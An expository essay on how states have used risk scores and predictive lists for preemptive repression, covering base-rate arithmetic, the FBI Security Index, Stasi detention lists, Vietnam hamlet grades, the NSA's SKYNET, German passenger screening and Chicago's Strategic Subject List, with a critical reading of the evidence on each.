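# Preemptive repression with predictive models: how risk scores have been used against populations, what they did, and what might limit them

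## What preemptive repression is and how a risk score works

Preemptive repression is coercion that a state uses to stop dissent before it happens. For example, police might arrest the organisers of a march a week early, or close the square where it was due to start. Reactive repression is coercion against dissent that has already appeared, such as beating or shooting people in a crowd. Governments did both long before they had computers. Since about 2010, many have also used statistical models and large databases to decide whom to watch, question, detain or attack. These models usually produce a risk score, a number or grade that ranks people or places by the estimated likelihood of some feared event.

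Scholars have not settled on terms for preemptive repression. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use "preventive repression" to mean anything governments do to reduce the risk that opposition groups threaten their power. *Seeing Protest Before It Happens* (2026) uses "anticipatory repression" for much the same thing. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, call early repression "prevention" and late repression "suppression", and they open with two episodes from Zimbabwe that illustrate the difference.

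In early 2011 a Facebook campaign called for a million citizens to march in Harare on 1 March against President Robert Mugabe, modelled on the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. On 19 February police arrested trade unionists, students, lawyers and workers who had allegedly been watching footage of those uprisings. CIVICUS's *Zimbabwe* (2011), a statement from an alliance of civil society groups, put their number at 45. Prosecutors charged them with treason, which can carry the death penalty. Nobody marched on 1 March. Police had threatened to crush any "Egypt-style" protest, and a local newspaper had reported armoured troop carriers in restive townships the day before, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Zim tense over anti-Mugabe protests call* (2011).

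On 1 August 2018, people protested in Harare over delayed election results. Soldiers and riot police fired live ammunition at protesters and bystanders, killing six people and injuring 35. Eight years later, the state had prosecuted no one for the shootings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Still No Accountability for Zimbabwe's 2018 Abuses* (2026). The BBC's *Zimbabwe army used 'unjustifiable' force in post-election clashes* reports that an official inquiry found the firing on fleeing people "clearly unjustified and disproportionate", but also blamed some opposition figures for incitement. The United States responded to the shootings with new sanctions, whereas in 2011 it had only expressed concern.

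Reactive and preemptive repression differ in timing, but they overlap slightly because soldiers who shoot one crowd may also hope to deter the next. In Zimbabwe this did not work for long. Protesters returned in January 2019 over fuel prices, and security forces killed 17 people. The two kinds also differ in how many people they kill. Dragu and Lupu note that mass atrocities tend to be reactive, while successful prevention relies more on surveillance and censorship. A fall in the number of protesters shot may therefore mean that a government has become less repressive, or that it has become better at preventing protest.

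Andirin and colleagues model a regime's decision whether to block a protest before it starts as a comparison of two losses. Blocking a protest brings a loss, ρ, because closing streets or cutting the internet disrupts trade and ties up police. A protest that goes ahead brings an expected loss, L*, which includes the chance of revolution and the losses from putting the crowd down by force. The regime therefore blocks a protest whenever it estimates that the probability of one exceeds ρ/L*. If L* is twenty times ρ, the cutoff is 5 percent. At that cutoff, the regime breaks even although nineteen in twenty interventions stop nothing.

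### The parts of a risk score

In 2011 the Zimbabwean police did not need a model, because the organisers had published the date and place. A risk score gives an estimate when nobody has announced anything. The best-documented scores come from criminal courts, mainly in the United States, where judges see them when deciding whom to release before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores in *Man and Machine*, and the sequence they describe is much the same whoever uses the score.

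A risk score starts with input data, the recorded facts about each person. Courts typically use age, current charges and criminal history, while political police might use keywords, movements and social ties. The developers then pick an outcome to predict, which must be something past records contain, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. They test many formulas on old cases in which both the inputs and the outcome are known, and keep the one whose predictions are closest to the actual outcomes. That formula then gives each new person a score, such as a 65 percent probability of re-arrest.

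Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the authorities act. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this is a value judgement. Data cannot settle whether a risk of 20 percent, or of 45 percent, should count as high. When a person's score passes the threshold, the system sends officials a notice, called a flag, and an official decides what to do. The official may know things that are not in the database, or may be swayed by things that do not matter. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases, American judges followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, and their rates of error about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. The trial did not test whether police officers with quotas would overrule a flag as freely as judges do.

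Risk scores can be written by hand or learned from data. The HCR-20, a checklist for violence among psychiatric patients, is close to a pure hand-written rule. Its designers chose 20 items from the research literature, gave each a weight of 0, 1 or 2, and had the clinician add them up. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, calls the weighting arbitrary, and the designers advised against fixed cutoffs. In a learned model, an algorithm derives the weights, and sometimes the form of the formula, from past cases. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a learned model called a random forest, which combines the results of many automatically built decision trees. Much of what courts use is between these two types. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American pretrial tool, has nine factors whose weights appear to come from a statistical regression, rounded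 to whole numbers so that a clerk can add them.

People can read a rule and dispute it line by line. Learned models are harder to inspect, and the evidence is mixed on whether they predict better than rules when there are only a few inputs, such as age and prior arrests. Their advantage is largest on text, images and sound, which contain far more patterns than anyone could write down.

Some scores also rank people, while others rank places. Person-based prediction scores a named individual and leads to a visit, an interrogation or detention. Place-based prediction scores an area, often for a particular period, and leads to patrols or the closure of a square. A mistake in an area's score affects everyone who lives there or passes through, rather than one person.

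### Rare threats and the two kinds of error

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an innocent person flagged, and a false negative is a real case missed. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, and raising it produces more false negatives. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and illustrate it with a population of a million people that includes ten real threats.

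Suppose ten people in a population of a million are real threats, and a test flags 99 percent of real threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag about ten real threats and about 10,000 innocent people, or 1 percent of the other 999,990. Precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is then about 0.1 percent. If one in ten of the million people were a real case, the same test would have a precision of about 92 percent.

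| In a population of one million | 10 real cases | 100,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | about 10 | 99,000 |
| Real cases missed | about 0 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | about 92% |

The test is the same throughout, and the results differ because of the base rate, the share of the population that has the feared trait or will do the feared act. A tool can do well on a group in which the thing it looks for is common and be close to useless on the general public. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a test that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999 percent of the people in the first column, and so would be more accurate than the one described here.

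Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relation in a formula. Let π be the base rate, and let LR, the likelihood ratio, be the rate at which the test flags real cases divided by the rate at which it flags everyone else. Then

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR)).

For the 99 percent test, LR is 99. For its flags to be right even half the time when ten people in a million are threats, LR would have to be about 100,000. Real instruments fall far below both figures. Pollanen examined COMPAS, a commercial score, using public data on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave its "high risk" label for violence to 39.6 percent of the people whom police later arrested for violence and 9.2 percent of the rest, an LR of 4.3. With a base rate of 17.3 percent, the label was correct 47 percent of the time. If LR stayed the same where only 3 percent are later arrested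 for violence, the label would be correct 12 percent of the time. Rescaling the scores would not help, since it leaves everyone in the same order.

Validation studies tend to report a different figure, the AUC, which measures how well a score ranks real cases above the others. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Six American pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC does not change with the base rate, but precision does. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70 percent when half the population are real cases and about 10 percent when 3 percent are.

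Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. They are right about the arithmetic, but the error rates that go into it can improve, and officials can test flagged people again. If the 10,010 flagged people took a second test that was equally accurate and fully independent of the first, about 10 real threats and 100 innocent people would remain, and precision would rise to roughly 9 percent. But second tests are seldom independent, because they draw on much the same files, and human review of thousands of alerts is slow, which removes the speed that made the system attractive.

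The arithmetic gives the number of innocent people flagged, but not how many a government will tolerate. Under Andirin and colleagues' rule, acting on flags with a precision of 0.1 percent makes sense to a government that thinks missing a threat is about a thousand times as bad for it as acting against an innocent person. If the action is a second look at someone's file, plenty of governments would accept so many false alarms. The calculation changes if the action is detaining 10,000 innocent people, which Anastasopoulos and Lian expect to cause the anger that the system was meant to prevent.

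### What the records leave out

Usually no one knows who the real cases are, though all these calculations assume that someone does. The data instead record a substitute for the act that officials fear. Arrests are a poor substitute for crimes because many crimes never reach the police, and the number that do depends on where the police look. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes this point about tools that predict re-arrest, the best of which are right just under 70 percent of the time. If police are more likely to arrest one of two people for the same conduct, the arrest records are biased, and so are scores based on them. This is true even if the tool gives the same score to any two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record, which is why its defenders call it objective. When police then act on the score and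 record what they find, they can create a feedback loop, in which the prediction produces the data that seem to confirm it.

Heavy policing can also make a score less precise. Pollanen gives a hypothetical example of two groups with the same true rate of violence, 3 percent, and a score that counts ten recorded risk markers. Among people who would never be violent, each marker turns up in 15 percent of the lightly policed group and 35 percent of the heavily policed one. The example assumes that people who will be violent carry the markers equally often in both groups. With the same cutoff, 64 percent of the people flagged in the lightly policed group would be violent, compared with 11 percent in the heavily policed group. In the Broward County data, the false positive rate for violence was 4.9 percent for white defendants and 14.2 percent for Black defendants. That gap is consistent with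 the effect in the example but doesn't prove that policing caused it.

Official records are an even weaker stand-in for dissent. No register lists the people who would have organised a protest, so a model has to learn from what officials recorded. Local officials have reasons to record more threats when their superiors want vigilance and fewer when their superiors want calm.

The other obstacle, which would remain even if the records were perfect, is that nobody can see what a detained person would have done if left alone. Outcomes exist only for the people whom the authorities released, which researchers call the selective label problem. Past interventions also distort the training data, and can make risk estimates too high or too low. If a programme has lowered the risk since the data were collected, the model will overstate it, which *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) calls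 "zombie predictions". If past cases turned out well because of an intervention, the model will score similar people as safe without it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) warns that such a model can screen out families who would benefit from help.

Court rulings occasionally make it possible to test predictions that people are dangerous. After a US Supreme Court ruling in 1966, New York had to move 967 patients out of maximum-security hospitals, though two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous. They went to ordinary hospitals and later into the community. Steadman and a colleague followed them for four and a half years and found that about four in five were not assaultive. Other researchers disputed that conclusion, sometimes heatedly, and hospital staff were still supervising many of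 the patients part of the time.

Alex (2015), in *Risikofaktoren für gravierende Rückfalldelinquenz*, traced 121 German prisoners whom prison authorities or prosecutors had considered highly dangerous. Courts refused to keep them in detention after their sentences, often because the law required new evidence of danger and there was none. Nineteen of them, or 15.7 percent, were later convicted of serious violent or sexual crimes, about the same rate as among ordinary released prisoners. The experts' ratings of dangerousness did not distinguish the nineteen from the rest. Convictions miss unreported crimes, so the true figure may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to support the original judgements.

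Without a court order, researchers can study courts that assign cases to judges at random. The defendants a lenient judge releases show what happens to the sort of people a strict judge would have jailed. This method leaves out the people every judge would jail, who may be the most dangerous. Pollanen acknowledges this and tests its effect by doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 percent. The likelihood ratio needed for a label to be right half the time then falls from 32 to 16, still far above the 2 to 6 that existing tools appear to reach. If a security service detains everyone above its threshold, researchers cannot make even this limited comparison, because no one with such a score is released.

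The march of March 2011 poses the same problem on the scale of a city. In *Zimbabwe*, a dispatch for TIME from Harare, Mavhunga attributed the empty park largely to the organisers, most of whom lived abroad and had nobody on the ground. A local analyst quoted there also pointed to military vehicles on the streets. Perhaps the arrests and the soldiers stopped a revolt, or perhaps there was never going to be one. Counting repressive acts does not settle the question, because regimes hide many of them and fear makes others unnecessary. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the repression outsiders observe can even fall as the total rises. Andirin and colleagues look instead at how predictable protests are, reasoning that if a regime is quick to prevent protests, few of those that still happen will have been predictable.

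## Scores and detention lists before police algorithms, 1940–2015

Security services graded people by dangerousness long before they had statistical models. In the United States and East Germany, they kept card files of people to arrest in a crisis. In South Vietnam, American officers turned questionnaires into security grades for villages, which helped determine where bombs fell. The Vietnam grades are now the most useful to researchers because a computer rounded them, so similar villages received different treatment and can be compared. Detention records usually don't allow such a comparison.

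### The FBI's Security Index

In 1940 the FBI, the US federal police and domestic intelligence agency, was compiling a list of people to detain if the country went to war, and grading them by how dangerous agents judged them to be. In July 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle, who oversaw the FBI, ordered an end to the grading. He wrote that the evidence was inadequate, that the standards were defective, and that judging how dangerous a person is without regard to time and circumstances was "impractical, unwise, and dangerous". J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, renamed the list the Security Index and continued it.

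In 1950, Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act over President Truman's veto, giving the government legal authority to intern people in an emergency if they might engage in espionage or sabotage. The FBI and the Justice Department already had their own detention plan and secretly disregarded the Act as "unworkable", according to *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era*, part of the report from the Church Committee's Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976.

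Most people on the index were leaders or active members of the Communist Party, or of groups that agents regarded as its fronts. The FBI kept further lists of Communists thought capable of sabotage, people to arrest first, and people against whom agents had too little evidence for the main index. The index reached about 26,000 names at the end of 1954, or roughly one in 6,000 Americans. The FBI then tightened its criteria and cut the index by about half, but moved many of the removed names to a reserve list. It added Martin Luther King to that list in 1962. Agents relied heavily on whom people associated with, and the Church Committee found that the FBI held massive files on law-abiding citizens who had associated with Communists, sometimes without knowing it.

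The government never detained anyone under the plan. An internal FBI record shows that in August 1955 the bureau created a Subversive Control Section to maintain the index and the detention programme. The FBI's wider files had more immediate effects, because the government checked its employees' names against them in its loyalty programme. Congress repealed the Act in 1971, but the FBI kept a successor list for several more years. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* concluded that the index had targeted thousands of citizens for detention and had clearly exceeded the limits Congress set.

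The FBI argued that Soviet intelligence used the Communist Party to recruit spies, and the committee accepted that this concern was well founded. The bureau also argued that convictions were a poor measure of its investigations' value because the investigations served to prevent crimes. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked at both convictions and prevention. It estimated that of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, 1.3 percent led to a prosecution and conviction, and about 2 percent gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. These figures cover the FBI's investigations in general and come from long after the index had peaked, but they suggest that this work rarely gave the bureau advance warning.

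The people on the index stayed free, but their later conduct doesn't show whether the FBI judged them correctly. Agents were predicting what these people would do in a war with the Soviet Union, and there was no such war.

### The Stasi's sealed envelopes

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, prepared for detention in more detail. One aim of its July 1967 order was to act suddenly to prevent any build-up of hostile forces. *Durchführungsbestimmung Nr. 1 zur Direktive 1/67*, from the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, describes the order and the lists that followed from it. By December 1988 the lists named 85,939 people, about one East German in 200, in categories that each had a planned treatment.

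| Category | Planned treatment in a crisis | People listed, December 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Arrest and imprisonment in Stasi remand prisons | 2,955 |
| 4.1.3 | Confinement in isolation camps | 10,726 |
| 4.1.4 | Closer surveillance of "unreliable" managers, with a view to replacing them | 937 |
| 4.1.5 | Registration as "hostile-negative" | 71,321 |

The camps were meant for people whose political reliability could not be guaranteed if the country had to defend itself, including opponents of the regime who had committed no crime. The archive's historians suspect that the 71,321 "hostile-negative" people would also have gone to the camps at the least sign of trouble.

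Officers kept the forms up to date and stored them in safes, in sealed envelopes that they could open only in a crisis. Local offices chose holiday camps, apprentices' hostels, restaurants and exhibition halls as holding sites. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, these sites were to be ready within 8 to 12 hours, and guards would normally move the prisoners to central camps after about six days. The Stasi never carried out the plan, even when mass protests brought the regime down in the autumn of 1989, so nobody knows whether the list would have worked.

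### What informers did to East Germany

The Stasi gathered its information mainly through unofficial informers, ordinary people who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 of them, or 0.84 percent of the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether places with more informers fared worse after German reunification in 1990.

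Simply comparing counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already disaffected, or where the economy mattered more. In East Germany, Berlin decided almost everything, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. Lichter and colleagues used this difference by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. To remove each county's own reasons for having many informers, they used instrumental variables, predicting its number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They then linked the counties to a long-running household survey, assigning people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell and following them until 2010.

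The researchers counted only informers who actively spied. These made up between 0.12 and 1.03 percent of a county's population, and 0.38 percent on average. In the study, with an increase of one standard deviation, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 people, trust in strangers fell by a tenth of a standard deviation and the share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points. Monthly income was 84 euros lower on average, about what the researchers would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. People also spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

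The estimates depend heavily on the study design. Across all counties, trust was slightly higher where there had been more informers, and the relationship reversed only when the researchers compared neighbours across a district border. They take this as evidence that the plain comparison was biased. In support, they show that voter turnout, unemployment and religion in the 1920s and 1930s did not differ in line with the later number of informers. The border comparison still assumes that nothing else relevant changed at those borders. With only 14 districts, statistical uncertainty is also hard to judge. Most results held up under methods designed for so few groups, but the finding that surveillance reduced self-employment became weaker.

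Political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the income gap became clear only in the mid-1990s, which fits the idea that mistrust came first and economic harm followed. Adjusting for the number of political arrests barely changed the results, so the informers themselves seem to have had an effect. Effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had lived under the Stasi only as children.

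The study shows that prevention can cause harm beyond the immediate disruption in Andirin and colleagues' model. In East Germany, some of the losses came years later and fell on people the Stasi had never arrested. A regime would probably not count these losses. The study does not test whether informers prevented dissent.

### How a questionnaire became a bombing grade

The Hamlet Evaluation System graded places instead of people. The United States and South Vietnam introduced it in 1967, during their war against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. At first, American advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the US government hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective method.

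From July 1969 advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed what the computer then did. It began by treating all five grades as equally likely. For each question it held a table of how often each answer would occur in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and it updated the probabilities with Bayes's rule:

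new probability of a grade ∝ old probability × chance of this answer in a hamlet of that grade.

Next the computer averaged the grades, weighted by their probabilities, counting A (very secure) as 5 and E (very insecure) as 1. A hamlet with a 60 percent chance of being an A and a 40 percent chance of being a B scored 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, which rounded up to an A. If the chances were 45 and 55 percent, the score was 4.45, which rounded down to a B. The computer did this separately for 19 groups of questions, then merged the rounded results two or three at a time. It merged two results by averaging them and rounding down, so an A and a B made a B.

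The formula looked more objective than it was. For one group of questions, the designers surveyed officers in the field to get the probabilities. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Large changes in a hamlet's score tracked real changes in security, but a difference as small as that between 4.49 and 4.51 meant almost nothing.

A hamlet's grade affected where bombs fell in South Vietnam. More than half of the air attacks there did not respond to fresh intelligence, and corps commanders planned most attacks in advance to fill a quota. The grade was one factor they considered, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

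### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above one. The two groups had been alike in earlier bombing, Viet Cong attacks and most other respects. In the next quarter, the share of months in which bombs or shells struck nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the threshold, against an average of 28 percent. In 1969 the computer calculated the grades but nobody circulated them, and falling below the threshold made no difference to bombing that year. The researchers also found no evidence that ground troops, naval forces or aid teams used the grades directly. They could therefore treat the side of the threshold on which a hamlet fell as a nearly random assignment to more or less bombing.

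The results below compare a hamlet that was bombed in 26 percent of the months until the American withdrawal, which was the average, with one that was not bombed in that period.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
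| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Village government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

American officials had expected the opposite. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences more severe. Others thought bombing would drive villagers into cities, where the government could control them, but Dell and Querubin found no large movement of people. Viet Cong troop movements alone would not explain the rise in guerrilla squads, because the squads' members were part-time fighters from the village itself, not regular troops.

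These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for guerrilla squads implies a 95 percent range from about 5 to 49 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Advisers might also have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify the bombing, but opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers showed a similar pattern, and so did the later movements of American troops. The results apply to hamlets that commanders bombed because of a marginal grade, not to places where they had good intelligence on a valuable target. Results also differ across wars. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, which Dell and Querubin cite, found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

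When bombing made a hamlet less secure, the hamlet's score fell in the next quarter, which made further bombing more likely. This feedback loop increased the danger itself, unlike one that only distorts police records. An analyst who checked old grades against later attacks would have found that low-graded hamlets were dangerous, and might have concluded that the formula had predicted the attacks well, even though the bombing had caused some of the danger.

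### The search for unknown terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials argued that the hijackers had left traces in visa, travel and telephone records that somebody could have connected. Several agencies began searching such data for patterns that might reveal terrorists whom nobody yet suspected. The FBI's earlier lists had instead been made up of people its agents could already identify.

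In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* that identifying terrorists automatically, through data mining or any other known method, was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. The committee thought it could be useful to start from a known suspect and trace that person's contacts, which resembles ordinary detective work. Searching a whole population for a suspicious pattern is much harder, because there are few past terrorists to learn a pattern from, and they may not resemble future ones. Banks can detect card fraud this way because they have huge numbers of confirmed frauds to learn from, and because a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call.

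In 2015, The Intercept published slides on SKYNET, a programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The programme analysed the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda. The agency had a clear reason to look for them, since American intelligence had found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by following a courier. Couriers avoid discussing plans by phone, but their travel, calling habits and SIM card swaps may still give them away. A ranking could reduce millions of phones to a list short enough for analysts to examine, and the NSA's presenters thought their early results were promising.

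The model was a random forest, the same type that Pennsylvania's parole board has used. Analysts knew of only seven couriers. They trained the model on six, tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, and repeated the process. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people. A version trained with additional known targets reduced that rate to 0.008 percent.

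The slides do not include the number of couriers in Pakistan, so calculating precision requires an assumption. If 1,000 of the 55 million phone users were couriers, the model would find 500 of them. At the lower error rate, it would also flag about 4,400 other people, so precision would be 500 / 4,900, or about 10 percent.

| Assumed number of couriers | Couriers flagged | Precision with 0.18% false positives | Precision with 0.008% false positives |
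|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The better version is far more selective than existing courtroom risk scores. It flags couriers at 6,250 times the rate for everyone else, while the equivalent ratio for the court tools is 2 to 6. Even so, at least about 8,800 of the 55 million would have to be couriers for half of the people it flags to be couriers. The error rates are also doubtful, because seven people are far too few to establish how many couriers a model misses, and those seven may have been the easiest to catch. Grothoff and Porup made similar criticisms of the testing in a 2016 article for Ars Technica.

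One of the highest-ranked people was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included travelling to interview militants. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The model had picked out someone who moved like a courier, as a reporter covering al-Qaeda may well do. The slides show a method for ranking phones, but they do not establish that the United States killed anyone on the basis of a score. They therefore do not support Grothoff and Porup's suggestion that such errors might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes.

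### Matching airline passengers in Germany

German police checked airline passenger matches by hand, so the share that were correct can be calculated without guessing the base rate. Under a European Union directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a police unit, which compares it with wanted lists and can also search the data for suspicious patterns. The German federal police began doing this in August 2018. By the end of March 2019, their computers had produced 94,098 matches from about 1.2 million passengers, of which officers confirmed 277, according to government figures that the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that April.

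The automated step therefore had a precision of 277 / 94,098, or 0.3 percent. Officers had to examine about 340 matches for every one they confirmed, and they examined roughly 440 a day. A main cause was that booking records often lack a date of birth, so a passenger could match a wanted person just by having a similar name. A confirmed match meant only that the passenger was the person on the list, and the directive covers serious crime as well as terrorism.

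Officials defend passenger screening on the ground that a person reviews each match before police act on it. The European Commission reported in 2020 that computers had flagged 0.59 percent of passengers across the Union, and that after review, units passed on the details of 0.11 percent. That is nearly one in five of those flagged, a far better ratio than Germany's early one. The defence is reasonable as long as a false match leads to no more than a few minutes of an officer's attention, and officers are free to reject 339 matches out of 340 and have something to check them against. With a wanted list, they can compare a birth date or a photograph, but they have no such record for someone a model has flagged as a future terrorist.

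## Police lists of people expected to commit or suffer violence, from 2012

Shootings in American cities seemed easier to predict than terrorism. Analysts looking for al-Qaeda's couriers had seven known cases to learn from, while Chicago had thousands of shooting victims, and its police already held long records on most of them. In 2012 the city's police department began using those records to score residents. Police in Florida and London kept lists with a similar purpose. These lists named people, unlike the crime maps that many departments also adopted. They dealt with crime rather than dissent, but researchers, auditors and courts could examine them, which security services rarely allow with their own.

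### Why a short list seemed possible

Shootings cluster among people who know one another. *Unraveling Gun Violence Epidemics Using Network Science* used six years of Chicago records to link people who had committed offences together, and found that 70 percent of nonfatal gunshot victims were in networks containing less than 6 percent of the city's population. Researchers at Harvard and Yale later modelled shootings as an infection that passes between associates. According to PBS, they found that social contagion played a key role in 63 percent of the shootings they studied.

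If violence spreads this way, police or social workers might reach the next victim or gunman in time to warn him or offer him help. But 6 percent of Chicago is about 160,000 people, and most of them will never be shot. Somebody has to rank the people inside the network to get a list short enough to act on.

### How Chicago built its list

The first version of the Strategic Subject List ranked people by their estimated risk of being murdered. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated this risk from two numbers, according to *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND Corporation evaluation (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The first was how many of a person's co-arrestees (people arrested with them) later became homicide victims. The second was how many later victims had been arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees. Both counts covered five years and gave more weight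 to recent links. The estimated risk rose more and more steeply with the number of links, and for some people it was thousands of times that of the general public. The developers took such figures as a sign that the formula was unstable, and capped the score at "500+".

Someone could therefore rank high without ever having been violent. The score estimated the danger to a person, and officers could not use it to tell a likely victim from a likely gunman.

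The police department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. A central police office then changed the selection using its own intelligence. The 426 people the department put on the list on 26 March 2013 were not simply those with the highest scores.

District commanders had to decide what to do with the names, with almost no guidance. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and sat in on 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers hold commanders to account. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. In most districts, officers made more contact with people on the list by visiting their homes or approaching them if they happened to notice them. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer.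 Only one district formally offered help, through joint visits by the commander and a charity worker.

### What the 2013 pilot changed

The police would not choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Because officials had adjusted the selection by hand, some of these people had risk scores as high as those of people on the list. The researchers estimated each person's probability of being listed, p, from age, sex, race, arrests, police contacts and network links. They then gave each unlisted person a weight of p/(1 − p), so that people who closely resembled list members counted most. The weighted group provided about as much information as an unweighted sample of 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower than that of the people on the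 list, at 209 against 269, and the researchers adjusted for that in the final estimates.

In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups in the year after the list appeared.

| Outcome over one year | Estimated ratio, listed to unlisted | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
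| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Officer recorded a street contact | 1.48 | 0.007 |
| Any interaction with police | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The list led to more police contact and no detectable gain in safety. Among the gun-violence outcomes, only arrests for shootings rose, and that result is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The ratio of nearly three between the groups comes partly from statistical adjustment, since the raw counts are closer.

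Saunders and colleagues considered whether police attention had provoked more shootings. They could not rule this out, because the records gave a shooting date for only five of the nine arrests, but they found no other sign of it. Extra contact with police did not account for the arrests either. Their explanation, which came from the police department, is that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. This may have solved some cases, but it also means that officers used a list of people at risk of being murdered to find suspects.

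The researchers also tested for a change in homicides across the whole city, which averaged 38 a month from 2004. Their time-series model showed 3.9 fewer homicides a month after the list began. They then repeated the test with false starting dates. For each of the six months before the real start, they found a similar or larger drop, such as 6.3 homicides a month for February 2013. Homicides were already falling before the list began, and the list had not caused the decline.

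A large effect was never likely, because the list contained so few of the people who were killed. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year. Three of the victims were on the list, 64 were unlisted people with links to earlier victims, 253 had been arrested before but had no such links, and 85 had no criminal record. Three deaths among the 426 people on the list is a rate of 0.7 percent, nearly 50 times the citywide rate, so the formula did find people in unusual danger. But even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have prevented less than 1 percent of the city's homicides.

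Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the department had never put a prevention strategy behind it, so we also cannot tell from their evaluation whether a better programme would have worked.

### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department was using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The later models predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or an offender in a shooting, within 18 months. Version 5 used the person's age at latest arrest, shootings and assaults they had suffered, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, their gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising. Version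 6 no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation.

It is less clear whether the model kept using network links. The inspector general found that training material describing co-arrests as an input was out of date by version 5. But View From the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* relays an investigation by the newspaper South Side Weekly, which interviewed the model's designer and concluded that a second step still adjusted people's scores based on their associates. Such an adjustment would explain how a young man with no arrest for violence or gun possession was one of 153 people with the maximum score of 500.

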